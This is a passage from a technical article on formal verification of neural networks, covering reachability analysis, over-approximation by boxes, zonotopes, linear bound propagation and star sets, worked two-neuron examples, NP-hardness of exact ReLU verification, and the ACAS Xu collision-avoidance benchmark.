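# Reachability and Lipschitz bounds for neural networks and learned dynamics

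## Reachable sets and what an over-approximation proves

Reachability analysis computes a system's reachable set, which contains every output or state the system can produce from a stated set of starting points. Computer scientists and control engineers developed it for programs and automatically controlled machines. Since about 2010, researchers have applied it to neural networks to prove statements such as "no input in this region makes the network choose that action". For most networks of useful size, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly in reasonable time, so a verifier (a program that tries to prove or refute such statements) computes a larger set that provably contains it. Lipschitz bounds, which limit how far outputs can move when inputs move, are one way to obtain the larger set.

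A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function to every coordinate, so layer i outputs zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). Most verification work concerns the activation function ReLU, σ(a) = max(0, a), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, outputting zero. Once we know which neurons are active, the whole network is a linear map plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with a piece for each pattern of active neurons. A network with N neurons has up to 2ᴺ patterns, as Goubault and Putot point out in their lecture slides *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks*.

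Let f be the network and X the set of inputs that the guarantee should cover. The reachable set is f(X) = {f(x) : x ∈ X}. A specification pairs an input set with a condition on outputs. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) write it as the implication "if x ∈ X, then f(x) ∈ Y", where Y is the set of acceptable outputs. The unsafe set U contains every output outside Y, so the specification is true exactly when f(X) and U do not intersect.

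### The proof and its blind side

An over-approximation is any set R that contains f(X). If R ∩ U is empty, then f(X) ∩ U is also empty because it lies inside R ∩ U, which proves safety. This holds no matter how the verifier computed R or how much larger R is than f(X).

Goubault and Putot give a network small enough to check by hand. It has inputs x₁ and x₂ and two ReLU neurons, which receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Output o₁ is the sum of the two neurons' values, and o₂ is the first minus the second. The network picks class 1 when o₁ ≥ o₂. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and each coordinate may shift by up to 0.1. Carrying a lower and an upper bound through each layer puts o₁ between 1.6 and 2.4 and o₂ between −0.4 and 0.4. The smallest possible o₁ exceeds the largest possible o₂, so the network picks class 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range. Both neurons are active over the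 whole input set, so o₁ = 2x₁ and o₂ = 2x₂, and the true reachable set is a square with sides of 0.4. The bounds give a square with sides of 0.8, which has four times the area but is still tight enough to prove the classification.

If the shift grows to 0.3, the same calculation gives o₁ between 0.8 and 3.2 and o₂ between −1.2 and 1.2. These ranges overlap, and the rectangle they form contains points such as (1, 1.1), where the network would pick class 2. No input produces such a point, because o₁ − o₂ is twice the value of the second neuron, and a ReLU neuron never has a negative value. The specification is therefore true for shifts of every size, but the bounds can prove it only up to a shift of 0.25.

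If R does not intersect the unsafe set U, the specification is proved. If R does intersect U, the overlap may consist entirely of outputs that the network cannot produce, so "no conclusion can be drawn", as Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) put it in *When to Trust AI*. Refuting the specification requires a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies in U.

One run of the network is enough to check a counterexample. The field's annual competition relies on this check when two tools disagree. The organisers accept a claim of violation only if the tool supplies an input that violates the specification, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

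An under-approximation contains only outputs that the system can produce, so if it intersects the unsafe set, the system is unsafe. Goubault and Putot define it alongside the over-approximation in *Set-based computation and abstract interpretation*. If the under-approximation doesn't intersect the unsafe set, the system could still be unsafe, because the under-approximation may leave out some outputs.

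### Distance

Many input sets consist of all inputs close to one known input, where closeness is measured by a norm, a function that assigns a length to a vector. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest of those absolute values. The ball of radius ε around an input contains every input whose difference from it has norm at most ε. In the ℓ∞ norm this ball is a box, so every pixel of an image may change by up to ε independently of the others.

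The Lipschitz constant of f on a region is the smallest number L such that ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs in the region. It is the largest factor by which f stretches the distance between two inputs. Any upper bound on L gives an over-approximation of the reachable set, because inputs within ε of x₀ have outputs within Lε of f(x₀).

The most common specification in the literature, local robustness, uses a ball of this kind. A classifier is locally robust at an input if it assigns the same label throughout the ball around that input. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) verify this from bounds on the outputs, much as in the small network above, by checking that the lower bound on the true class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score.

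### Soundness, completeness and tightness

A method is sound if everything it declares safe is safe under the stated assumptions. A verifier that uses over-approximation is sound if R contains f(X). A method is complete if it eventually proves every true specification and refutes every false one. Liu and colleagues split completeness into two requirements: the method never answers "unknown", and it never reports a violation where there is none. They treat finishing in finite time as a separate property. Some programs answer "violated" as soon as the over-approximation leaves the acceptable set. A sound program can give that answer wrongly, so a "violated" verdict without a counterexample does not prove that the specification is false.

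Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound, and so is one that takes R to be the whole output space. A sound method's usefulness depends on its tightness, meaning how little the over-approximation adds to the true reachable set. Bounds on the small network were loose by a factor of four in area at both sizes of shift, but the proof still succeeded at 0.1 and failed only at 0.3. How tight a verifier must be therefore depends on how near the true reachable set comes to the unsafe one.

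Complete verification is computationally hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding such specifications for ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any Boolean formula in the standard 3-SAT form into a ReLU network that can produce a certain output exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers can still be quick on the networks people care about, since the theorem concerns only the worst case.

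### Testing and attack

Testing and adversarial attacks explore the reachable set from inside, because each output they compute is a point of f(X). A tester runs the network on finitely many inputs from X, while an attack searches for a violation, usually by following the network's gradient. A single unsafe output from either proves that the network is unsafe on X. If neither finds one, there may still be unsafe outputs between the points they tried.

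The slides in Lattice Land's *Neural network verification by abstract interpretation* classify attacks as complete but unsound. The label makes sense if we treat an attack as a verifier that returns "safe" whenever it finds no counterexample. Such a verifier is complete, which here means only that it accepts every true specification, because a true specification has no counterexamples. It is unsound because it also accepts a false specification whenever the search misses. For example, SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, contains specifications with counterexamples that its designers planted so that standard gradient attacks would have trouble finding them.

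Testing and over-approximation are useful together because f(X) contains every tested output and lies inside R. In the small network with a shift of 0.3, the smallest o₁ found at the corner inputs is 1.4, and the bounds guarantee that o₁ is at least 0.8. The true minimum is therefore between 0.8 and 1.4, so the guaranteed lower bound is at most 0.6 below it.

### ACAS Xu

The standard example in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which Katz and colleagues describe in detail. Its developers first built it as a lookup table from sensor readings to manoeuvres. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about memory on certified avionics hardware, and a prototype replaced it with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

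Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which network is used. Every network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

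Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that no such number is enough, because the inputs are continuous and a faulty region can sit between the simulated points. They wrote ten specifications instead. The third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In numbers, the input set is a box:

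- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- angle to the intruder within 0.06 radians of straight ahead;
- intruder's heading at least 3.10 radians relative to the aircraft's own, which is almost exactly opposite;
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, and intruder's speed at least 960.

The unsafe set contains every combination of scores in which "clear of conflict" scores lowest. The Reluplex verifier proved the specification for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours of computing.

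Reluplex found counterexamples to other specifications. Under the eighth, if the intruder is at a large vertical separation and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advisory or report clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input for which it did neither, confirming a discrepancy with the lookup table that had also appeared in simulation. Under the second specification, "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex refuted this for 35 networks, but the behaviour proved acceptable on inspection because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample shows that the network and the specification disagree, but engineers have to decide which one to correct.

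In 2017, verification timed out on the seventh specification, which covers nearly the whole input space of one network, and on the first specification for four networks. Tools now solve such problems routinely. The 2026 competition used 186 combinations of network and specification from ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools decided all of them, 139 as true and 47 as false.

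### What is under analysis

These results concern the advice that a network gives at one instant. They do not prove that aircraft will not collide, because that also depends on how the aircraft then move. Katz and colleagues left the connection between advice and collisions to future work. Goubault and Putot, in *Reachability and stability analysis of controlled and hybrid systems*, call the analysis of a network alone "open loop", in contrast to the closed loop, in which a controller and the system it steers (the plant) affect each other over time.

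In a closed loop, the plant has a state x, such as position and velocity, that changes according to ẋ = g(x, u, w), where u is the control signal and w is a disturbance such as wind. A network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds u constant between readings. Goubault and Putot describe this setting in *Analysis of control systems*. The reachable set at time t contains every state that some permitted starting state and disturbance can lead to, and the union of these sets over all times up to a horizon is often called a tube or flowpipe. As before, an over-approximation is enough for a proof. If the computed tube misses an obstacle, so does every trajectory of the modelled system, and if the computed set at the final time lies inside a target region, every trajectory arrives there. But the proof now also depends on an environment class, meaning the plant equations, disturbances, sensor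 model and timing that its author wrote down.

When nobody has a usable equation for the plant, a network trained on data can take its place. Such a model, called learned dynamics, predicts the next state from the current state and action. LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, uses a shallow ReLU network trained to approximate the motion of a two-dimensional quadrotor. The task is to verify that a second network, the controller, keeps this approximate quadrotor stable. A successful proof applies to the trained approximation, and it extends to the quadrotor itself only with a bound on the approximation error. The benchmark cersyve instead builds the dynamics of nine control tasks into the network under test, along with the control policy, and requires a guarantee over the entire bounded state space.

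### Origins

The oldest technique is interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore developed in the 1960s to control numerical error. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and computes with the pair. Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977, extends the idea to whole programs. An analyser runs the program on descriptions of sets of values, such as intervals, and every step must keep all the values that could occur. In 1978 Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs added convex polyhedra, which can record relations between variables. Control theory added the element of time, and in the 1990s researchers built tools that over-approximated the reachable states of hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching, such as a digital controller on a physical plant.

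Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella brought these ideas to neural networks in 2010. They replaced the networks' smooth activation functions with piecewise linear approximations and passed the result to a general-purpose logic solver. When the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they refined the approximation and tried again. The method worked for networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. Two approaches from 2016 handled larger networks by relying on assumptions. Bastani and colleagues searched only neighbourhoods so small that no ReLU switches between active and inactive, which leaves a linear problem that is easy to solve. Huang and colleagues replaced a neighbourhood with a finite set of points, so they could conclude that a network was safe only if those points represented the rest.

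Reluplex dropped both assumptions in 2017 and handled ReLU neurons directly, splitting the problem into "on" and "off" cases for a neuron only when necessary. In 2018 AI2, a verifier by Timon Gehr and colleagues, gave up completeness and returned to abstract interpretation, carrying an over-approximating shape through the network layer by layer. Liu and colleagues say it scales well for that reason. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) presents a tool that takes a similar approach, propagating intervals and other shapes. PyRAT came third in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds the network's output between linear functions of its input and splits the problem into cases when those bounds don't decide it.

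## Propagating boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds through a network

A verifier over-approximates a network's reachable set by propagating a description of the input set through the layers. Descriptions that capture more of the dependencies between neurons take more computation.

A network with two neurons is enough to compare the main kinds. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and it computes:

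- a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₁ = max(0, a₁)
- a₂ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = max(0, a₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

This is output o₁ of Goubault and Putot's small classifier, now over a larger input set. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) builds its worked example on the same two neurons. Both a₁ and a₂ range from −2 to 2 over the input set, so both neurons are unstable, meaning the input to each ReLU can be positive or negative. A stable neuron's input keeps one sign, so its ReLU needs no approximation.

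We can find the true range of y by cases. If both neurons are active, y = 2x₁. If only one is active, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and if neither is, y = 0. None of these exceeds 2, and y is never negative, so the true range is [0, 2].

### Boxes

A box stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, and interval bound propagation carries boxes through the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the linear step in terms of the box's centre μ and its radius r, which is half the width in each coordinate. The box around the image of Wx + b has

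μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. Absolute values appear because the worst case moves every input to whichever end hurts most, and the sign of the weight determines which end that is. The ReLU step is easier. ReLU never decreases, so the interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so r′ = (2, 2), and both a₁ and a₂ have the interval [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ each have the interval [0, 2], so the box bound on their sum y is [0, 4], twice as wide as the true range.

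Reaching the value 4 would require h₁ and h₂ to both equal 2. h₁ = 2 only when x₁ = x₂ = 1, and h₂ = 2 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. No input meets both conditions, but two separate intervals cannot represent this. The pairs (h₁, h₂) that the network can produce form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which covers half of the box.

The bounds become loose in the linear layer, before any ReLU. The true set of pairs (a₁, a₂) is a diamond with area 8, since |a₁| + |a₂| is at most 2, while the box around it has area 16. ReLU then maps that box exactly onto another box. Each further linear layer can loosen the bounds in the same way, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be "quite weak" for general networks. They aim to train networks for which the bounds are tight.

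Gowal and colleagues avoid the loss in the last linear layer with little computation. If the specification concerns a combination cᵀz of the outputs, they merge c into the last layer's weights and bound the combination directly. This is enough to prove the classification that boxes failed to prove when each input of Goubault and Putot's classifier could shift by 0.3. Over those inputs, the second neuron is at least 0.4, so o₁ − o₂, which is twice its value, is at least 0.8.

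### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments. A verifier represents one by writing every neuron as a constant plus multiples of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each ranging from −1 to 1. Neurons that share a symbol vary together. The AI2 verifier already used zonotopes, but its general-purpose treatment of ReLU was slow and imprecise. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) replaced it with one designed specifically for ReLU and called the resulting system DeepZ.

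The inputs of the example are x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. Linear layers need no approximation, because a linear combination of such expressions is another one:

a₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and a₂ = ε₁ − ε₂.

Together these describe the diamond exactly. The loss comes at the unstable ReLUs. Over an interval [l, u] that contains zero, the graph of ReLU has a bend, and DeepZ encloses it in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two parallel sloping ones. Singh and colleagues show that the slope λ = u/(u − l) gives the parallelogram the smallest area. The enclosure is

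h = λa + μ + με_new, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The symbol ε_new stands for the unknown distance between the ReLU and the middle of the parallelogram. No other neuron uses it yet, so any relation between this distance and the other neurons is lost.

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both ½:

- h₁ = ½ + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂ + ½ε₃
- h₂ = ½ + ½ε₁ − ½ε₂ + ½ε₄
- y = 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄

The symbol ε₂ cancels in the sum. The absolute values of the remaining coefficients add up to 2, so the range extends 2 to either side of the centre, giving [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than the box's 4, but the lower bound is looser, because part of each parallelogram lies below zero, although a ReLU never outputs a negative value. A verifier that computes both ranges can intersect them to get [0, 3].

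DeepZ handled much larger networks than the 300-neuron networks of ACAS Xu. On a network with 88,500 hidden units that classifies MNIST handwritten digits, it reached a verification accuracy of 97% when every pixel could change by up to 0.1. The average running time was 133 seconds.

### Linear bounds and backward substitution

Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU between two lines that need not be parallel. For an unstable neuron with input a between l and u, the lines are

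αa ≤ max(0, a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid because the line is then at or below zero for negative a and at or below a for positive a.

Two systems introduced this scheme at almost the same time. One is CROWN, by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. The other is DeepPoly, from the 2019 paper by Singh, Gehr and colleagues. Both work backwards from the quantity they want to bound:

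1. Write the quantity as a linear function of the last hidden layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron with one of its two lines. For an upper bound, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper line and a neuron with a negative coefficient gets its lower line. For a lower bound it is the other way round.
3. Replace each a with its formula in terms of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

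In the example, the upper line of both neurons is ½a + 1. Substituting backwards gives

y ≤ (½a₁ + 1) + (½a₂ + 1) = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2.

For the lower bound, taking α = 0 for both neurons gives y ≥ 0 immediately.

What remains is to find the extreme value of a linear function over the input set, which needs no search. For a box with lower corner ℓ and upper corner u, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the formula

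min (pᵀx + q) = (p⁺)ᵀℓ + (p⁻)ᵀu + q,

where p⁺ keeps the positive entries of p and p⁻ the negative ones. In other words, each input with a positive coefficient goes to its lower end and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper end. For the maximum, the ends swap. The largest value of x₁ + 2 is 3, so the bounds on y are [0, 3]. Other input sets have formulas that are just as short. Over an ℓ₂ ball of radius ε around x₀, for instance, the minimum is pᵀx₀ + q − ε‖p‖₂.

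The substitution has to go all the way back to the inputs, because x₂ cancels only there. If we stopped at the hidden layer and inserted the intervals [0, 2] for h₁ and h₂, the upper bound would be 4 again. Singh and colleagues show the same effect at the output of their longer example, which adds a second layer of ReLUs after these two neurons. DeepPoly bounds the scores of the two classes by [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap and so don't show which class wins. Backward substitution on the difference of the scores puts it between 1 and 4, so the first class wins.

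The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must compute every neuron's input range before it can start. CROWN finds these ranges by running the whole backward procedure for each neuron of the first hidden layer, then the second, and so on. Interval bound propagation can compute them much faster, but its wider ranges make the lines looser.

### Choosing the slope

The upper line is already the lowest valid one, but we can choose the slope α of the lower line. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, makes it parallel to the upper line. In the example, this gives α = ½ and y ≥ x₁ ≥ −1, so Fast-Lin gets the same range as the zonotope, [−1, 3]. CROWN and DeepPoly instead set α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the lines, which is 1 when u > |l| and 0 when u < |l|.

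Zhang and colleagues tested the change on a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer. The largest ℓ∞ radius that each method could certify, averaged over 100 images, rose by 21%, from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997 with CROWN. The time per image rose from 1.53 to 3.57 seconds. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the radius rose by 26%.

However, area is only a proxy for the bound we care about. When l = −u, as in the example, every slope leaves the same area. DeepPoly breaks the tie with α = 0 and gets y ≥ 0, while CROWN's published rule uses α = 1 and gets y ≥ 2x₁, so guarantees only y ≥ −2.

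The best slope depends on which quantity is being bounded. For example, the true minimum of y − x₁ is 0. Setting α = ½ for both neurons gives this lower bound exactly, while α = 0 and α = 1 both give −1. The zonotope also gives the exact bound, because y − x₁ = 1 + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄ is never negative. DeepPoly therefore bounds y more tightly than DeepZ does, but y − x₁ less tightly.

α-CROWN, which goes back to *Fast and Complete* (2020), treats the slopes as variables and optimises them for the question at hand. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes the method as a recursion. Let φₖ(c) be a lower bound on cᵀz, where z is the output of layer k. Then

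φₖ(c) = max over α of [φₖ₋₁(Wᵀg(α)) + bᵀg(α) + h(α)],

where g(α)ᵀa + h(α) is a linear lower bound on cᵀReLU(a). The term Wᵀg(α) is the backward substitution through one linear layer. For y in the example, c = (1, 1), g(α) = (α₁, α₂) and h(α) = 0, so y is at least (α₁ + α₂)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂. The minimum of this over the input box is −2 times the larger slope. Maximising over the slopes sets both to zero and recovers the exact lower bound, 0.

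In a real network, the verifier finds good slopes by gradient ascent. It computes the bound, differentiates it with respect to all the slopes, moves them a small step along the gradient and clips them to [0, 1]. The bound is sound at every step, so the verifier can stop at any time. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) states that T steps require T full backward passes and treats DeepPoly as the case T = 0.

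Optimisation does not improve the upper bound of 3, because that bound uses only the upper lines. In deeper networks it can help indirectly, because better slopes in early layers narrow the ranges [l, u] of later neurons, which lowers their upper lines.

### Star sets

A star set is like a zonotope whose variables obey linear inequalities of any kind, where a zonotope allows only the limits −1 and 1. It has the form {c + Vs : Cs ≤ d}. Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, set out how to carry one through a network. A linear layer turns c into Wc + b and V into WV, and leaves the inequalities alone. For an unstable ReLU, the relaxed version of the method adds one variable t for the neuron's output, with three inequalities:

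t ≥ 0, t ≥ a and t ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities cut out a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU over [l, u]. Two of its sides are the lower lines with α = 0 and α = 1, so a star set keeps both lines, while DeepPoly has to choose one. Singh and colleagues explain that if DeepPoly kept both, backward substitution would have to combine the lower lines of different neurons in every possible way, and p neurons with positive coefficients would produce 2ᵖ bounds. For y, the four bounds would be 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. A star set avoids this growth by storing the inequalities without combining them and using a linear programming solver to find the extreme values.

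For the example, the solver would find that t₁ + t₂ lies between 0 and 3. It would also prove y − x₁ ≥ 0 from the same star, without requiring a choice of slope. The upper bound is still 3 because each triangle constrains only one neuron, so nothing rules out overestimating both at once. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons receive 1 and output 1, but the triangles allow each output to be as large as 1.5.

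Antal and colleagues also describe an exact version, which splits a star in two at a = 0. It sets the neuron's output to zero where a is negative and leaves the value unchanged elsewhere. The example ends with four stars, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons, and their union gives the true range [0, 2]. However, the number of stars can double with every unstable neuron, so the exact version becomes impractical as networks grow. Antal and colleagues' own contribution is to extend both versions to unbounded input sets and to other piecewise linear activations, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero.

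### What each method costs

Suppose every layer has n neurons. The table compares the number of multiplications needed to bound all the neurons of the k-th layer, ignoring constant factors except for boxes.

| Method | Linear layer | Unstable ReLU | Bounds on y | Work at layer k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | loses dependence | exact for a box | [0, 4] | 2n² |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | exact | parallelogram | [−1, 3] | n²p, with p noise symbols |
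| Linear bounds, α = 0 | exact | two lines | [0, 3] | kn³ |
| Star set, relaxed | exact | triangle | [0, 3] | two linear programs per neuron |
| Star set, exact | exact | two cases | [0, 2] | up to twice as many stars per unstable neuron |

For n = 1,024, propagating a box takes about 2 million multiplications per layer, and Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole calculation takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. A zonotope for an MNIST image starts with 784 symbols, one per pixel, and gains another for every unstable neuron. Even with only the initial 784, a single layer of that width takes more than 800 million multiplications.

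Linear bounds for one output take little computation. Li and colleagues compare the backward pass to an ordinary gradient calculation. Most of the computation goes into the ranges l and u, because every neuron in the network needs its own backward pass. Taking all 1,024 neurons of a layer back through one earlier layer takes about a billion multiplications. Zhang and colleagues give the total for m layers as O(m²n³), and report that CROWN needs about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. The calculations for neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other, so graphics processors can run them in parallel. Singh and colleagues note that a verifier can also save time by stopping the substitution at an intermediate layer and using the ranges stored there, though this loosens the bounds.

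### Smooth activations, products and attention

Backward substitution works for any operation that we can enclose between two linear functions. The sigmoid and tanh activations curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones, so Zhang and colleagues treat them in three cases.

- If the input is always positive, the straight line between the ends of the graph lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it.
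- If the input is always negative, the tangent lies below and the line between the ends lies above.
- If the input can have either sign, the upper line starts at the left end of the graph and touches the curve at some point to the right of zero, which the verifier finds by binary search. The lower line is constructed in the same way from the right end.

CROWN takes about 20% longer with these activations than with ReLU. DeepZ requires parallel bounding lines, so it gives both lines the curve's smallest slope on the interval, which for an S-shaped function is the slope at one of the ends. The curve rises at least this fast everywhere on the interval, so it stays below the line through its right end and above the line through its left end. For tanh on [−1, 1], the slope is about 0.42, and the lines are 0.42a + 0.34 and 0.42a − 0.34.

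Newer activations such as GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, aren't S-shaped. α-CROWN has bounding lines designed for GELU, but *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) reports a general method that verifies more specifications than α-CROWN even on GELU networks, both before and after optimisation. On MNIST networks, the method was 1.4 to 1.9 times slower for all but one of the activations tested.

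Products of two uncertain quantities arise in control problems and in transformers, the networks behind language models. If p is at least l_p and q is at least l_q, then (p − l_p)(q − l_q) cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

pq ≥ l_q p + l_p q − l_p l_q.

The other corners of the box for p and q give another lower bound and two upper bounds, and all four bounds together form the McCormick envelope. When p and q both lie in [−1, 1], the lower bounds are −p − q − 1 and p + q − 1. Each alone can fall to −3, but their average is the constant −1, which is the true minimum of pq. Li and colleagues point out that any weighted average of the two is also a valid lower bound, so a verifier can tune the weight, like α.

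A transformer's attention layer multiplies two matrices, the queries and the keys, to get a table of scores. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and a second product uses these weights to average a set of value vectors. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the usual approach, which encloses each operation between linear functions. Softmax is difficult to enclose this way because each weight depends on all the scores in its row.

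Most methods enclose softmax before multiplying by the coefficients c that come from later layers. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) combines the two steps and finds the exact minimum of cᵀsoftmax(s) when each score has its own interval. cᵀsoftmax(s) is a weighted average of the entries of c, and raising the score sⱼ moves that average towards cⱼ. At the minimum, therefore, scores are at their upper bounds where the entry of c is below the average and at their lower bounds where it is above. Once the entries of c are sorted, only the switching point is unknown, so a row of K scores has at most K + 1 candidates instead of 2ᴷ. The minimum is exact over the box formed by these intervals, but the box ignores any dependence between the scores.

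### Polynomial and hybrid zonotopes

An ordinary zonotope cannot represent a product of noise symbols such as ε₁ε₂, so *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) encloses the product of two zonotopes in another zonotope. A polynomial zonotope keeps products and powers of symbols, so it can represent curved sets, such as the parabola segment {(ε, ε²)}, and additions and multiplications are exact. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) uses a matrix version to account for manufacturing variations in analog hardware.

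Sigmoids still need an enclosure, since no polynomial equals a sigmoid on an interval. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, argue that existing tools choose the wrong polynomial by using Taylor expansions, which are accurate near one point but can fail badly across a wide set. They use Chebyshev expansions, which fit the whole interval. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1] with polynomials of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times wider. The same approach gives what they believe is the first polynomial enclosure of softmax.

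Hybrid zonotopes add symbols that can only be −1 or 1, along with linear equations that relate the symbols. A two-valued symbol can represent whether a ReLU is active or inactive, so a hybrid zonotope can describe the ReLU's graph exactly. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, limit the number of two-valued symbols. They rank the unstable neurons by the area of their triangles, represent the highest-ranked ones exactly and use relaxations for the rest. In the two-neuron example, treating only h₁ exactly would leave the upper bound at 3, because at x₁ = x₂ = 1, h₁ is 2 and the triangle still allows h₂ to be 1. Treating both neurons exactly lowers the bound to 2.

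## How relaxation, splitting and exact search trade tightness for time

In the two-neuron network, treating both ReLUs exactly lowered the upper bound on y from 3 to its true value of 2, but the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. Most verifiers therefore start with a fast, loose relaxation and split the problem into cases only where the relaxation fails to decide it.

### Why exact verification is hard

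The NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues builds a ReLU network from a 3-SAT formula, which joins clauses with "and". Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Take the clause "p or not q or r", and write true as 1 and false as 0. A single ReLU computes its value:

1 − max(0, 1 − (p + (1 − q) + r)).

If all three parts are false, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause gets the value 0. If at least one part is true, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause gets the value 1. The values of all n clauses add up to n only when every clause is true, so the network can output n if and only if the formula has a solution.

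Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction must also exclude values between 0 and 1. One way is to compute x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x. This is zero at 0 and 1, and positive in between. A second output sums these terms, and the specification requires the sum to be zero. The network has a single hidden layer, and its size grows in proportion to the size of the formula.

Most computer scientists believe that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. If they are right, every sound verifier that runs in polynomial time fails to prove some true specifications, whatever relaxation it uses. Safety is also harder to confirm than a violation, because no known method always gives a short proof that no counterexample exists.

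Particular problems can be much easier than this worst case. To prove the third ACAS Xu specification for 42 networks, Reluplex split cases 52,080 times, or about 1,240 times per network. The deepest nesting of splits averaged 22, in networks of 300 neurons. Larger input sets can take much longer. Katz and colleagues proved local robustness around one input in 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and just over four hours for 0.1. Four tools in the 2026 competition even solved all 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

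### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Star sets use a triangle, which is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU as a function of its input a. Placing a triangle at every unstable neuron gives a linear program, whose solution is the best bound that any method relaxing each ReLU separately can reach. For y, this bound is 3.

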